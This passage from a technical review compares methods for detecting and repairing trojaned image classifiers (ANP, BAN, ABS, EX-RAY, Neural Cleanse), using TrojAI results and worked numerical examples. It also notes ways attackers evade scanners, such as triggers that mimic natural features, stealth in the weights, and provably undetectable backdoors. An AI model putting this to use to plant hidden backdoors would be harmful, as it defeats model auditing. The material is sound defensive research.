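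With 500 clean pictures and α = 0.2, ANP reduced the attack success rate to below 1 per cent for five of six attacks and to 4 per cent for the sixth. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Against Blend, the attack that mixes a faint noise pattern into the whole picture, ANP removed 233 neurons and reduced the success rate from 100 to 0.5 per cent.

That result did not hold up when Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, ran ANP with its default settings on their own Blend model. The trigger still worked on 97 per cent of pictures. ANP did much better on their other four attacks, leaving success rates between 0.4 and 14 per cent. The method can also be sensitive to its settings. In Wu and Wang's own experiments, searching harder for the worst noise, with ten steps per round instead of one, left Blend with a success rate of 31 per cent, because too many benign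 neurons then looked suspicious.

### From disturbed neurons to a detector

BAN, short for "detecting Backdoors activated by Adversarial neuron Noise", uses the same maximisation to decide whether a model is trojaned. Xu and colleagues reason that noise on ordinary neurons spreads mistakes over all labels, while noise on trojan neurons sends them to the target label. The claim about ordinary neurons is only roughly true, since Wu and Wang's clean model also favoured one label in its mistakes. Noise alone was also unreliable, because results varied a lot between random starts.

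BAN therefore adds a second step, which tries to separate the trojan's features from ordinary ones. Let *z* be the activations that enter the final layer. BAN looks for a mask *m*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each activation, that minimises

Loss(*z*·*m*) − Loss(*z*·(1 − *m*)) + λ·sum(*m*).

The activations that the mask keeps should lead to the correct label, and those it leaves out should lead to a wrong one. Without the last term, the size penalty, the mask tends to fill up with ones. The left-out part is then all zeros, which gives the final layer no information, and its loss is about 2.3, the same as guessing evenly among ten labels. Xu and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier method, BTI-DBF, which lacks the penalty.

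Finally, BAN runs clean pictures through the disturbed network, passes only the left-out activations to the final layer, and counts the resulting labels. If most pictures get the same label, it reports a trojan. The search doesn't require a suspected target label, so BAN doesn't have to repeat it for each label. Scanning a CIFAR-10 model took 56 seconds, compared with 298 seconds for FeatureRE.

Xu and colleagues tested 360 CIFAR-10 models: 20 trojaned models for each combination of three network designs and five attacks, plus 20 clean models of each design. BAN classified 350 correctly, or 97.2 per cent. It flagged none of the 60 clean models, and five of the ten trojaned models it missed were Blend models. Average accuracy was 61 per cent for Neural Cleanse, 73 for FeatureRE, 79 for UNICORN and 86 for BTI-DBF with the missing penalty added. UNICORN flagged 20 of the clean models and FeatureRE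 flagged ten. The results for UNICORN and FeatureRE need some caution because Xu and colleagues had to change both methods' settings. With the default settings, FeatureRE failed even on simple patches and UNICORN flagged every model as trojaned.

BAN also worked against two attacks designed to make trojan features resemble ordinary ones, including one whose trigger works only on images from a single victim label. The SRI detector did little better than chance on triggers of that kind, although the two methods were tested on very different collections of models.

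BAN uses clean pictures equal in number to 1 per cent of the training set, or 500 for CIFAR-10, whereas ABS can work with ten. Its penalty λ also needs careful tuning. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask's values added up to 7,898 out of a possible 8,192 at λ = 0.7, but to only 597 at λ = 0.8. Xu and colleagues used 0.75, in the middle of that drop. They chose λ by the size of the mask, which a defender can do without knowing whether the model is trojaned, but a different network may need a different value.

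### Later tests

BAN can also repair a model by retraining it to give correct labels while the noise is present. In Xu and colleagues' tests on five attacks, this cut the original triggers' average success rate to 2.2 per cent. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested several repair methods, including BAN's. They report that other triggers can still succeed on more than 90 per cent of pictures after a repair has cut the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing.

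They conclude that the trojan remains after its original trigger stops working. Some of the alterations' success may have another cause, because they were calculated separately for each image, and such alterations also fool clean models. Still, a low success rate for the original trigger does not show that a model has been repaired. Reese and colleagues also describe complete trojan removal as an unsolved problem.

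The older methods have done less well as detectors when compared with newer ones. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) tested their scanner against baselines that included ABS, ANP and the data-free detector, and it beat these three in most settings. Their scanner doesn't use the model's internals. It repeatedly changes possible triggers and checks how many pictures each one causes the model to label differently. Popovic and colleagues still say that access to a model's internals is fundamentally helpful, and they blame the older methods' weaker results on assumptions about how a trojan works.

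Most of the attacks in these tests were also easier to detect because they did little to hide their traces in the model's weights. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), attackers have mostly focused on hiding triggers in images or features, and common attacks become much harder to find or remove once they also hide their traces in the weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, some trojans evade every efficient detector, even when the defender can read every weight.

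### How the methods differ

ABS, the SRI detector and the data-free detector assume that a trojan depends on few neurons, while ANP and BAN assume only that trojan neurons react to noise differently from other neurons.

| Method | What it changes | Basis for choosing neurons | Data needed | Produces a trigger? | Assumption about the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | One neuron's activation | Elevation of one label on every picture | One clean picture per label | Yes | Raising one neuron is enough to reveal it |
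| SRI detector | A growing group of activations in the penultimate layer | Attribution to labels the model did not choose | A few clean pictures and hundreds of labelled models | No | A few neurons carry it and are partly active on clean pictures |
| Data-free detector | The input image | Weights learned during the search | None beyond the model | Yes, as a stamped pattern | A few neurons respond to the trigger on any background |
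| ANP (repair only) | Weights and biases of all neurons | Greatest increase in loss | About 500 clean pictures | No | Its neurons are unusually sensitive, and the model can do without them |
| BAN | Weights and biases of all neurons, then a mask on the last features | Greatest increase in loss | Clean pictures equal to 1% of the training set | No | Noise sends mistakes to the target label, and its features are separable from ordinary ones |

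## How well the scans separated trojaned from clean models

ABS scores a model by REASR, the share of held-out images that the model assigns to the target label when a reconstructed trigger is applied. In the original 2019 tests, trojaned models almost always scored higher than clean ones, but in the larger TrojAI tests ABS flagged hundreds of clean models.

### The 2019 evaluation

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, covering seven network designs and six datasets. Most of the models came from seven pairings of a network with one of two small-picture datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs with 43 labels. For each pairing, they trained 20 clean models and 23 trojaned ones. The triggers were five patches (squares, irregular shapes and scattered pieces), two perturbations and the two Instagram filters. They trained three models for each patch, poisoning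 1, 9 or 50 per cent of the training data. The perturbations needed 50 per cent, because smaller shares gave a low attack success rate. The remaining trojaned models were nine ImageNet models and seven that other researchers had published. ABS received one picture per label.

The table gives REASR in per cent for most of the pairings. The number after ResNet is the number of layers.

| Dataset | Network | Patch triggers | Perturbation triggers | Highest clean model |
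|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 100 | 90–100 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 100 | 90–100 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 90–100 | 100 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 90–100 | 100 | 60 |
| Traffic signs | Network in Network | 97–100 | 100 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | VGG | 100 | 95–100 | 65 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-110 | 93–100 | 98–100 | 53 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 100 | 100 | 20 (one model) |
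| Street scenes | Fast R-CNN | 77–98 | – | 5 (one model) |

In every row, the trojaned models scored higher than the clean ones. The gap is narrowest for the first two CIFAR-10 networks, but this seems less worrying given that only two of the 20 clean VGG models reached 80 per cent and most scored below 65.

A single cut-off for all networks would still make mistakes. One street-scene model, with a picture of a bomb as its trigger, scored 77 per cent, below the highest scores among clean CIFAR-10 models. The rows separate so well partly because each one compares models of the same design trained on the same data. A defender with one downloaded model has no such group for comparison, so ABS is supposed to use 100 random neurons from the same model instead. Liu and colleagues reported raw scores, so the evaluation doesn't measure how well that outlier test works.

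The evidence on clean models is also limited outside the two small-image datasets. The tests included only one clean model each for ImageNet, street scenes, face recognition and age estimation. In the later *EX-RAY* experiments, Liu and colleagues ran ABS on 17 clean ImageNet models, and it flagged seven as trojaned.

### Three harder tests

Liu and colleagues also tried ABS without any real pictures. They made one artificial picture per label by model inversion, which adjusts an image until the model strongly assigns it a chosen label. REASR was at least 80 per cent for all but three of the 23 trojaned CIFAR-10 models. The artificial pictures produce much higher logits than photographs do, and the reconstructed triggers sometimes could not overcome them. Liu and colleagues used only one network design and don't claim that the approach works in general.

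They then scanned 30 models from the public Caffe Model Zoo without knowing whether any were trojaned. Fifteen of the models estimated age group and the other fifteen estimated gender. ABS built patches from one picture per label, and Liu and colleagues tested the patches on 1,000 other pictures. One age model assigned 88 per cent of the patched pictures to the 25–32 group, while no other age model exceeded 57 per cent. They call that model suspicious, "or at least faulty". Its accuracy was 71 per cent, against an average of 75 per cent.

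One gender model labelled 86 per cent of the stamped pictures "female", but this is weaker evidence. The other gender models scored between 55 and 83 per cent. If the 1,000 pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, an accurate model would label half of them "female" without the patch.

The third test used triggers that work on only one victim label, a type of trigger that ABS mostly excludes. Liu and colleagues planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 ResNet, each of which made the model classify one label's pictures as the next label in the list. Because the triggers didn't affect other pictures, ABS needed five extra pictures per label to check its patches. It found nine of the ten triggers, each with a REASR of 100 per cent. It missed the one that made the model classify horses as ships, which had a REASR of 17 per cent.

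However, "deer" also scored 100 per cent in the clean comparison, because of a patch that looked like antlers. No other clean label scored above 50 per cent. The scores in this test are all close to multiples of one sixth, so each is probably based on six pictures. It is much easier to find a patch that flips six pictures of the same kind than one that works on every label, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that label-specific scanning produces more false alarms.

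### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

The ABS paper's case against Neural Cleanse depends on a table of detection rates, excerpted below. All figures are percentages for patch and perturbation triggers.

| Dataset | Network | ABS, one picture per label | Neural Cleanse, one picture per label | Neural Cleanse, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 98 | 22 | 67 |
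| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 98 | 27 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 100 | 7 | 73 |
| Traffic signs | Network in Network | 100 | 22 | 78 |
| Traffic signs | VGG | 99 | 22 | 60 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-110 | 98 | 33 | 67 |

As with the filter results, Liu and colleagues compare the average REASR for ABS with the share of trojaned models in which Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label, averaged over five runs. If every trojaned model had a REASR of 60 per cent, the ABS column would show 60, but a scanner with a cut-off of 88 would detect none of them. Nearly all the scores were close to 100, so the true detection rate would probably also be high. Because the two columns measure different things, the table isn't a reliable comparison of detection rates, but this doesn't reverse the ranking of the two scanners.

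The table also leaves out false alarms. A separate experiment measured them for Neural Cleanse, with one picture per label. At its default settings, Neural Cleanse correctly classified 85 per cent of the clean Network in Network models and all the clean VGG models. Lowering the weight on patch size raised its detection of trojaned VGG models from 27 to 60 per cent, but reduced the share of clean VGG models that passed to 72 per cent. A fair comparison would set both scanners to the same false-alarm rate and count how many trojaned models each found.

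The trigger size also favoured ABS. Most of the triggers covered about 6 per cent of the picture, a size at which Neural Cleanse had already begun to fail. On CIFAR-10 VGG models, Neural Cleanse found every trigger of up to 4 per cent, 40 per cent of those at 6 per cent, and none that were larger. ABS ran with a size limit of 6 per cent, so the triggers in the test were just small enough for it. The two methods might have scored nearly the same on triggers of 4 per cent with plenty of pictures, while ABS would have needed a higher limit for triggers of 14 per cent.

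ABS has a clearer advantage in speed when a model has many labels, because it searches for ten triggers regardless of the number of labels. These are the total scanning times with one picture per label:

| Dataset | Labels | Network | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Network in Network | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-110 | 21 minutes | 23 minutes |
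| Traffic signs | 43 | Network in Network | 4 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 43 | ResNet-110 | 26 minutes | 14 hours |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | VGG | 1.4 hours | unfinished |
| Faces | 2,622 | VGG | 5.1 hours | unfinished after 96 hours |

Stimulation took five hours for the face recogniser because the network has millions of neurons, while reconstruction took five minutes. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the times include the 100 random neurons in the outlier test. If the times exclude those neurons, a full CIFAR-10 scan could take longer with ABS than with Neural Cleanse.

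ABS and Neural Cleanse are too slow to be practical for models that locate several objects in one picture. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners like these took an average of 50 hours for each such model in TrojAI's tenth round, where the time limit was ten minutes.

### Polygon triggers in TrojAI

The TrojAI rounds provided far more clean models than the 2019 evaluation, and many of their triggers worked on only one victim label. In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues ran plain ABS on the public models from rounds 2 to 4. The table shows the results for polygon triggers. As in the filter tests, they chose settings that would miss few trojaned models. The last column, calculated from the model counts, shows the accuracy of calling every model clean.

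| Round | Size limit | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct verdicts, ABS | Correct verdicts, all called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 pixels | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 71% | 67% |
| 3 | 1,600 pixels | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 70% | 67% |
| 4 | 1,200 pixels | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 44% | 78% |

ABS found at least 92 per cent of the trojaned models in every round. It also flagged about 40 per cent of the clean models in rounds 2 and 3, and 70 per cent in round 4. These results are better than those for filters, but in the first two rounds they are only slightly better than ignoring the models, and in round 4 they are much worse.

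Round 4 had fewer clean pictures, which probably explains much of the decline. If a meaningless patch has an even chance of flipping each picture independently, it has a one-in-four chance of flipping both of two pictures, but less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping all of ten.

These experiments also allow a fairer comparison with Neural Cleanse, because Liu and colleagues reported verdicts from both scanners on the same round 2 models. ABS found 254 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 218 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse found 180 and wrongly flagged 332. ABS did better on both measures, but its developers ran the test and had more experience tuning ABS than Neural Cleanse.

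### Natural triggers

Many of these false alarms came from natural triggers, patterns that flip a clean model's prediction because they resemble a real feature of the target label. The antlers on CIFAR-10 and the central symbol on the blue octagonal signs are examples. Natural triggers also occur in models that people use. In a clean, publicly downloadable ImageNet model, Liu and colleagues found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made the model classify 78 per cent of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak.

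Every accurate classifier has natural triggers if the patch can be large enough. Replacing 80 per cent of a hummingbird picture with part of a junco picture will almost certainly, and correctly, produce the label "junco". A scanner's size limit therefore has to be smaller than the smallest natural trigger and at least about as large as the attacker's trigger. Raising the limit can only add natural triggers. When two labels are very similar, the smallest natural trigger may be no larger than a planted one, and then no size limit can separate them.

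One of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models shows this overlap. They had planted a trigger between "car" and "airplane", and the smallest patch they could reconstruct for that pair had a size of 21. The smallest patch between "airplane" and "ship" was also 21, although that pair had no planted trigger. Neural Cleanse and ABS both treat a small effective patch as a sign of a trojan, but patch size does not distinguish these two pairs.

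Liu and colleagues stamped reconstructed patches on pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the model further. The smallest patch for the planted pair then grew to 106, while the one between "airplane" and "ship" grew only to 50. On average over five trojaned models, planted triggers grew from 19 to 97. In five clean models, natural triggers grew from 26 to 60, and these models lost more accuracy than the trojaned ones. A planted trigger is an extra shortcut that a model can unlearn with little loss of accuracy, but the model needs a natural trigger's features to tell the two labels apart.

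Other tests suggest that natural triggers are not always this strong. Reese and colleagues searched for small patches on the traffic signs in round 11, using both clean and trojaned models. On some trojaned models, the search reproduced the attacker's trigger. Excluding those cases, the patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models, but less reliably than planted triggers, which change the classification of nearly every picture. The researchers conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores in that round. The near-identical signs in round 2 may have made it an unusually hard case.

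### How EX-RAY recognises a natural trigger

EX-RAY is an add-on that checks the triggers a scanner has found. It is based on the idea that a natural trigger should use the features that distinguish the victim label from the target label, while a planted trigger should use features largely unrelated to that distinction.

The method works on the activations in one late layer, usually the second-last convolutional layer. Let *p* be the activations from a picture with the victim label V, and *q* those from a picture with the target label T. EX-RAY looks for a mask *M*, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature map, that satisfies two conditions:

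the rest of the network labels (1 − *M*)·*p* + *M*·*q* as T

the rest of the network labels (1 − *M*)·*q* + *M*·*p* as V.

In other words, swapping the masked feature maps between the two pictures must also swap their labels. A mask of 1 everywhere always works if the model classifies both pictures correctly, since it swaps the whole layer. EX-RAY starts there and uses gradient descent to make the mask as small as possible by minimising

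sum(*M*) + *w*₁·(error on the first condition) + *w*₂·(error on the second condition).

Each weight becomes large when its error exceeds a threshold and small again when the condition holds. The search therefore restores a broken condition before it goes back to shrinking the mask. EX-RAY finds a mask for two labels, not just two pictures, by pairing the available pictures at random and adding up the losses of all the pairs.

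It computes two masks in this way. The first, *M*₁, separates clean V pictures from clean T pictures. The second, *M*₂, separates clean V pictures from the same pictures with the reconstructed trigger on them. The trigger counts as natural if

sum(min(*M*₁, *M*₂)) > 0.8 · min(sum(*M*₁), sum(*M*₂)),

which means that the overlap must exceed 80 per cent of the smaller mask.

For example, suppose the layer has three neurons, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the logits are V = *a* and T = *b* + *c*.

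| Picture | *a* | *b* | *c* | V logit | T logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean V | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | V |
| Clean T | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | T |
| V with a natural trigger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | T |
| V with a planted trigger | 5 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 9 | T |

Swapping *a* alone between the clean pictures gives the V picture the values 0 and 1, so the model labels it T. The T picture gets the values 5 and 6 and keeps its label. Swapping *b* alone also changes only the V picture's label. Both labels change only when *a* and *b* are swapped together, so *M*₁ contains both.

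The natural trigger in the third row works by removing the evidence for V. Its mask *M*₂ contains only *a*, which is also in *M*₁, so EX-RAY dismisses the trigger. The planted trigger acts through *c*, which does not help separate the clean pictures. Its mask has no overlap with *M*₁, so EX-RAY keeps the alarm.

The example also shows why EX-RAY requires both conditions. With the first condition alone, *M*₁ could contain only *b*, and the natural trigger's mask would not overlap with *M*₁. In round 2, a version of EX-RAY that used only the first condition kept 157 correct detections, while the full version kept 198. Both left the same 19 false alarms.

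Because the masks depend on random pairings and few pictures, two masks for the same features can differ. EX-RAY therefore also tests each mask in the other's place. If *M*₁ can swap the labels of clean and stamped V pictures, and *M*₂ can swap the labels of V and T pictures, the trigger counts as natural even when the masks overlap little. Liu and colleagues require each swap to work on more than 80 per cent of pictures. EX-RAY classifies the model as clean only if every trigger the scanner found counts as natural.

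### What EX-RAY gained and what it missed

The add-on removed most of the false alarms from polygon scans, but it also dismissed some real trojans.

| Round | Trojaned models flagged, before → after | Clean models flagged, before → after | Correct verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 88% |
| 3 | 235 → 200 | 208 → 46 | 87% |
| 4 | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 | 86% |

EX-RAY dismissed between 15 and 23 per cent of the polygon trojans that ABS had found, and up to 30 per cent of the filter trojans. On the composite, reflection and hidden-trigger attacks, it reduced the number of clean models flagged from 53 to 10 but also dismissed one of the 16 trojaned models.

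Whether this is a good trade depends on how common trojans are. About a third of the models in the round 2 polygon test were trojaned, a far higher share than one would expect in a public repository. If a user scanned 10,000 models and 100 of them were trojaned, plain ABS would flag 92 of the trojaned models and about 3,900 clean ones at the round 2 rates. With EX-RAY, the scan would flag 72 trojaned models and about 340 clean ones. Far fewer models would need a closer look, but more than four out of five of the alarms with EX-RAY would still be false.

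The TrojAI leaderboard tested the combination on secret models with both kinds of trigger. TrojAI ranked entries by cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. An entry that gives every model a 50 per cent chance of being trojaned has a loss of 0.693, and the programme's target was half that.

| Round | ROC-AUC, ABS alone | ROC-AUC with EX-RAY | Loss, ABS alone | Loss with EX-RAY |
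|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.892 | 0.685 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.900 | 0.541 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.322 |

In round 4, ABS alone was little better than chance at ranking models, and its loss was higher than if it had answered 50 per cent for every model. With EX-RAY, the scanner met the target in all three rounds and ranked first in rounds 2 and 4. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Liu and colleagues tuned the combined scanner on the public models and don't say whether they tuned ABS alone as carefully.

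Reese and colleagues list similar scores, between 0.90 and 0.92, for entries from Purdue University in the first four image rounds. Most of the ABS team was at Purdue, but the list doesn't show which scanner each entry used. In round 4, an entry from SRI International had a slightly higher ROC-AUC than Purdue's, 0.93 against 0.90.

EX-RAY also helped other scanners. With it, Neural Cleanse flagged 73 clean round 2 models instead of 332, though its correct detections fell from 180 to 127. EX-RAY added much less to an SRI detector that trains a classifier on features of the reconstructed triggers, raising the share of correct verdicts from 86 to 88 per cent. That detector had apparently learned from examples to ignore most natural triggers.

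Simpler ways of comparing triggers with real features were less accurate. One measured the distance between the activations of stamped pictures and those of clean target pictures. In round 2, it left 93 false alarms and kept 188 correct detections, while EX-RAY left 19 and kept 198. But EX-RAY's results depend on the choice of layer. In the last convolutional layer, it left only six false alarms but kept 141 correct detections.

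Liu and colleagues describe one failure of each kind. In a clean model, two signs looked so alike, even in their central symbols, that almost any small disturbance could make the model mistake one for the other, including patterns that resembled neither symbol. ABS found such a pattern, and EX-RAY did not reject the false alarm because the pattern shared few features with the real difference between the signs.

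The other failure was a trojaned model whose victim and target signs differed mainly in whether the border was red or white. The trigger was a red polygon, which used the same colour features that separate the two signs, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. This overlap was accidental, but an attacker who knows about EX-RAY could choose such a trigger on purpose.

Liu and colleagues tried a related attack, training a CIFAR-10 model so that stamped pictures produced activations like those of the target label. The scanner still flagged the model at every strength of the attack that left it usable. At the highest of these strengths, the trojaned model's accuracy fell from 89 to 82 per cent, and the scanner also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The attack does not change clean models, so the false alarms probably rose because Liu and colleagues had to loosen the scanner's settings to catch the trojan.

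### Independent tests and later versions

Qiu and colleagues reran the released code of three detectors, ABS, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, on attacks that each should handle. The trigger was a white patch that covered 3.5 per cent of the picture and worked on every label. ABS missed a model that they had trojaned by poisoning 11 per cent of the training data, although the trigger worked on nearly every picture. This was an ordinary attack, with a poisoning rate close to the 9 per cent that Liu and colleagues had used.

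Neural Cleanse had problems of its own. It cannot detect a trojan in any model with two labels, such as the gender models from the Caffe Model Zoo. If the smallest patches for the two labels have sizes *t*₁ and *t*₂, the median lies halfway between them, and both are the same distance from it. The median distance is then that same number, so the anomaly index is always

1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67,

well below the cut-off of 2. Neural Cleanse also failed on most of the larger networks that Qiu and colleagues tried. Of eight pairings of a network with a dataset, it told the clean model from the trojaned one only for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. They still judged it the most robust of the three detectors, the opposite of the ranking in the ABS paper. Their results show that ABS can fail under ordinary conditions, but a few hand-picked failures cannot establish how often it does.

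In *AGNES*, Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) describe a tool for traffic-sign classifiers that keeps the ABS trigger search but stimulates far fewer neurons. They say that the first stage of ABS, stimulating every neuron in turn, is slow and that most of the resulting candidates don't lead to a trigger. AGNES runs the model on clean pictures, groups neurons in each layer that have similar activations, and stimulates only the neuron nearest the centre of each group.

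Dhonthi and colleagues expect the neurons that respond to a trigger to have similarly low activations on clean pictures and so to fall into the same group. They found this in a trojaned model they examined. But a harmless neuron may have equally low activations on clean pictures and end up at the centre of the group. Stimulating it would reveal nothing about the trojan, because neurons with similar activations can have very different effects on the output.

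AGNES also changes how ABS stimulates convolutional layers, raising only the selected positions in a feature map and leaving the rest unchanged. According to Dhonthi and colleagues, the released ABS code sets the whole map to the same value, which they consider too strong because no real picture would raise every position that high. They report that AGNES is faster and more accurate than existing methods in many cases.

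## Whether one neuron is enough, and trojans spread over many

ABS works only if raising a single neuron's activation is enough to reveal the trojan. This assumption held for every model Liu and colleagues studied, but they warn that it may fail when several neurons have to act together. Later researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary trojaned models, and few have measured it directly.

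### Three ways to carry a trojan

Suppose the target label's logit has to rise by 10 points to overtake the correct label's. Suppose also that the trojan's neurons are in the last layer before the logits and have zero activation on clean pictures. Each neuron then adds its weight times its activation to the target logit. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways to produce the rise. The reachable activation is the highest value that a picture with the trigger produces.

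| Trojan | Neurons | Weight of each | Reachable activation | Logit gain from one | Logit gain from all | Activation needed by one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Redundant | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 5 |
| Group-only | 10 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 12 | 25 |

ABS can detect the redundant trojan as easily as the single-neuron one, because stimulating any of the four neurons leads to the target label and the scan has to find only one of them.

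In the group-only trojan, each of the ten neurons adds 1.2 points. Together they add 12, which is enough. Eight add only 9.6, which is too few, so at least nine have to be active at once. One neuron alone would need an activation of 25, more than eight times what the trigger produces.

Contributions don't always simply add. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes relu(*a* + *b* − 10), and neither *a* nor *b* can exceed 8. Either one alone has no effect, but both at 8 give an output of 6. On a clean picture where both are zero, each one's NSF is flat throughout its reachable range.

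### Neurons and directions

A trojan can involve many neurons and still have a simple structure. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations, which together define a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space specifies how much to change each activation relative to the others. Raising one neuron's activation moves the point in a direction that leaves the other 511 activations unchanged.

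Abad and colleagues estimate a trojan's direction by comparing a layer's average activations on clean pictures, μ_clean, with its averages on the same pictures with the trigger, μ_trig:

*d* = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. In the group-only example, the trigger raises ten activations by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged. The length of this change is √(10·3²), or about 9.5, so *d* is about 0.32 for each of the ten neurons and 0 for the others. This trojan is spread over ten neurons but concentrated in the single direction *d*. Moving a clean picture's activations 9.5 units along *d* raises the target logit by 12 points and changes the label, while moving them the same distance along one neuron's axis raises it by only 3.8.

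Some evidence also suggests that single neurons aren't the natural units of a trojan. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka and colleagues describe ghost neurons as "poly-semantic", meaning they respond to ordinary patterns as well as to the trigger. Their heatmaps for one such neuron highlight both the trigger and other parts of the picture.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses average differences of the same kind to calculate a direction in vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into small squares and process them together. Changing the activations or weights according to this direction reduced the attack success rate. However, calculating the direction requires pictures with the trigger, so a defender scanning an unknown model would have to find it some other way. The paper states that the technique is not intended as a defence.

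### Evidence that trojans concentrate

Models in the ABS paper had two to eight compromised neurons on average, which is some evidence that trojan behavior is concentrated in a few neurons. The two highest averages, 8.0 for face recognition and 7.0 for age estimation, come from neuron hijacking, where the attacker picks the neurons. The averages for the other combinations of network and dataset ranged from 2.0 to 6.0.

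These counts are weaker evidence for the one-neuron assumption than they seem. Liu and colleagues compared each candidate with the best one in its model, so every model had at least one compromised neuron by definition. The better evidence is that the best REASR was usually close to 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues also don't say which layers the neurons were in. A trigger's signal passes through successive layers, so several compromised neurons may carry the same signal towards the target label at different layers.

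In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019; not the team that developed BAN) trojaned a traffic-sign model using a small square as the trigger. They recorded the activations of the 128 neurons in its last convolutional layer, with and without the trigger. The trigger raised the sum of the activations, the square root of their summed squares and the highest single activation. The highest activation rose the most, as one would expect if a few neurons respond very strongly.

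They then removed neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. At the first threshold, about 32, which was the highest activation on any clean picture, the trigger still had a high success rate. Lowering the threshold to 7 reduced the success rate from 81.6 to 48.4 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.9 to 95.2 per cent. A threshold of 6 reduced the success rate only a little further, to 43.0 per cent, and accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent. So the strongly activated neurons contributed to the trojan, but the remaining neurons could still carry it on more than 40 per cent of pictures. The experiment covered only one network and one trigger.

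*CatchBackdoor* (2021) describes a scanner that searches for critical paths of neurons through the network. In four trojaned models, more than half of the top ten neurons for the scanner's reconstructed examples were also top neurons for pictures with the real trigger. This suggests that a small set of neurons responds consistently to a trojan, but doesn't show that any one of them is enough.

### A theorem about robust training

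Sikka and colleagues present a theorem that robust training of a trojaned model concentrates the attributions on a small set of features that encode the trigger. Robust training here means training that makes the trigger keep working after small changes, such as a slight shift in colour.

The proof considers a model with two labels, *c* = 1 and *c* = −1. The last layer before the output has features *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The model's score is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ·*z*ᵢ, and a positive score means label 1. The loss is

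*g*(−*c*·Σ*w*ᵢ·*z*ᵢ),

where *g* never decreases, so a score on the wrong side costs at least as much as one on the right side. The attribution of a feature is simply its weight.

Now suppose that a small change to the picture can move each feature by up to δ. The most harmful change lowers every feature that supports the correct answer and raises every feature that opposes it. This costs the model δ·Σ|*w*ᵢ| points of score, so robust training minimises

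*g*(δ·Σ|*w*ᵢ| − *c*·Σ*w*ᵢ·*z*ᵢ).

One step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

Δᵢ = *g*′·(*c*·*z*ᵢ − sgn(*w*ᵢ)·δ),

averaged over the training pictures. Here *g*′ is the slope of *g*, and sgn(*w*ᵢ) is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. Take label 1 as the target. On a picture with the trigger, a positive weight grows if its feature is stronger than δ and shrinks if the feature is weaker.

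Sikka and colleagues then average these changes over the set *s* of trigger features, counting each according to its weight:

Δₛ = Σ*w*ᵢ·Δᵢ / Σ|*w*ᵢ| = *g*′·(γₛ − δ), with γₛ = *c*·Σ*w*ᵢ·*z*ᵢ / Σ|*w*ᵢ|.

The quantity γₛ is the average strength with which the trigger features support the target label. If γₛ is below δ, training pushes the weights of these features towards zero. Sikka and colleagues conclude that a more robust trigger depends on fewer, stronger features.

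For example, let δ = 1, *g*′ = 1 and the step size be 0.1, and start with three features that each have a weight of 0.2. On a picture with the trigger, their values are 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight grows by 0.1·(4 − 1) = 0.3 at each step, and the other two shrink by 0.05. After four steps, the weights are 1.4, 0 and 0.

If ten features each have a value of 3, every weight instead grows by 0.2 at each step, and none disappears. The theorem therefore explains why training discards weak features, but it doesn't limit the number of moderately strong ones. The group-only trojan in the table has ten neurons, each with an activation of 3, and all of them could survive this kind of training if δ is below 3.

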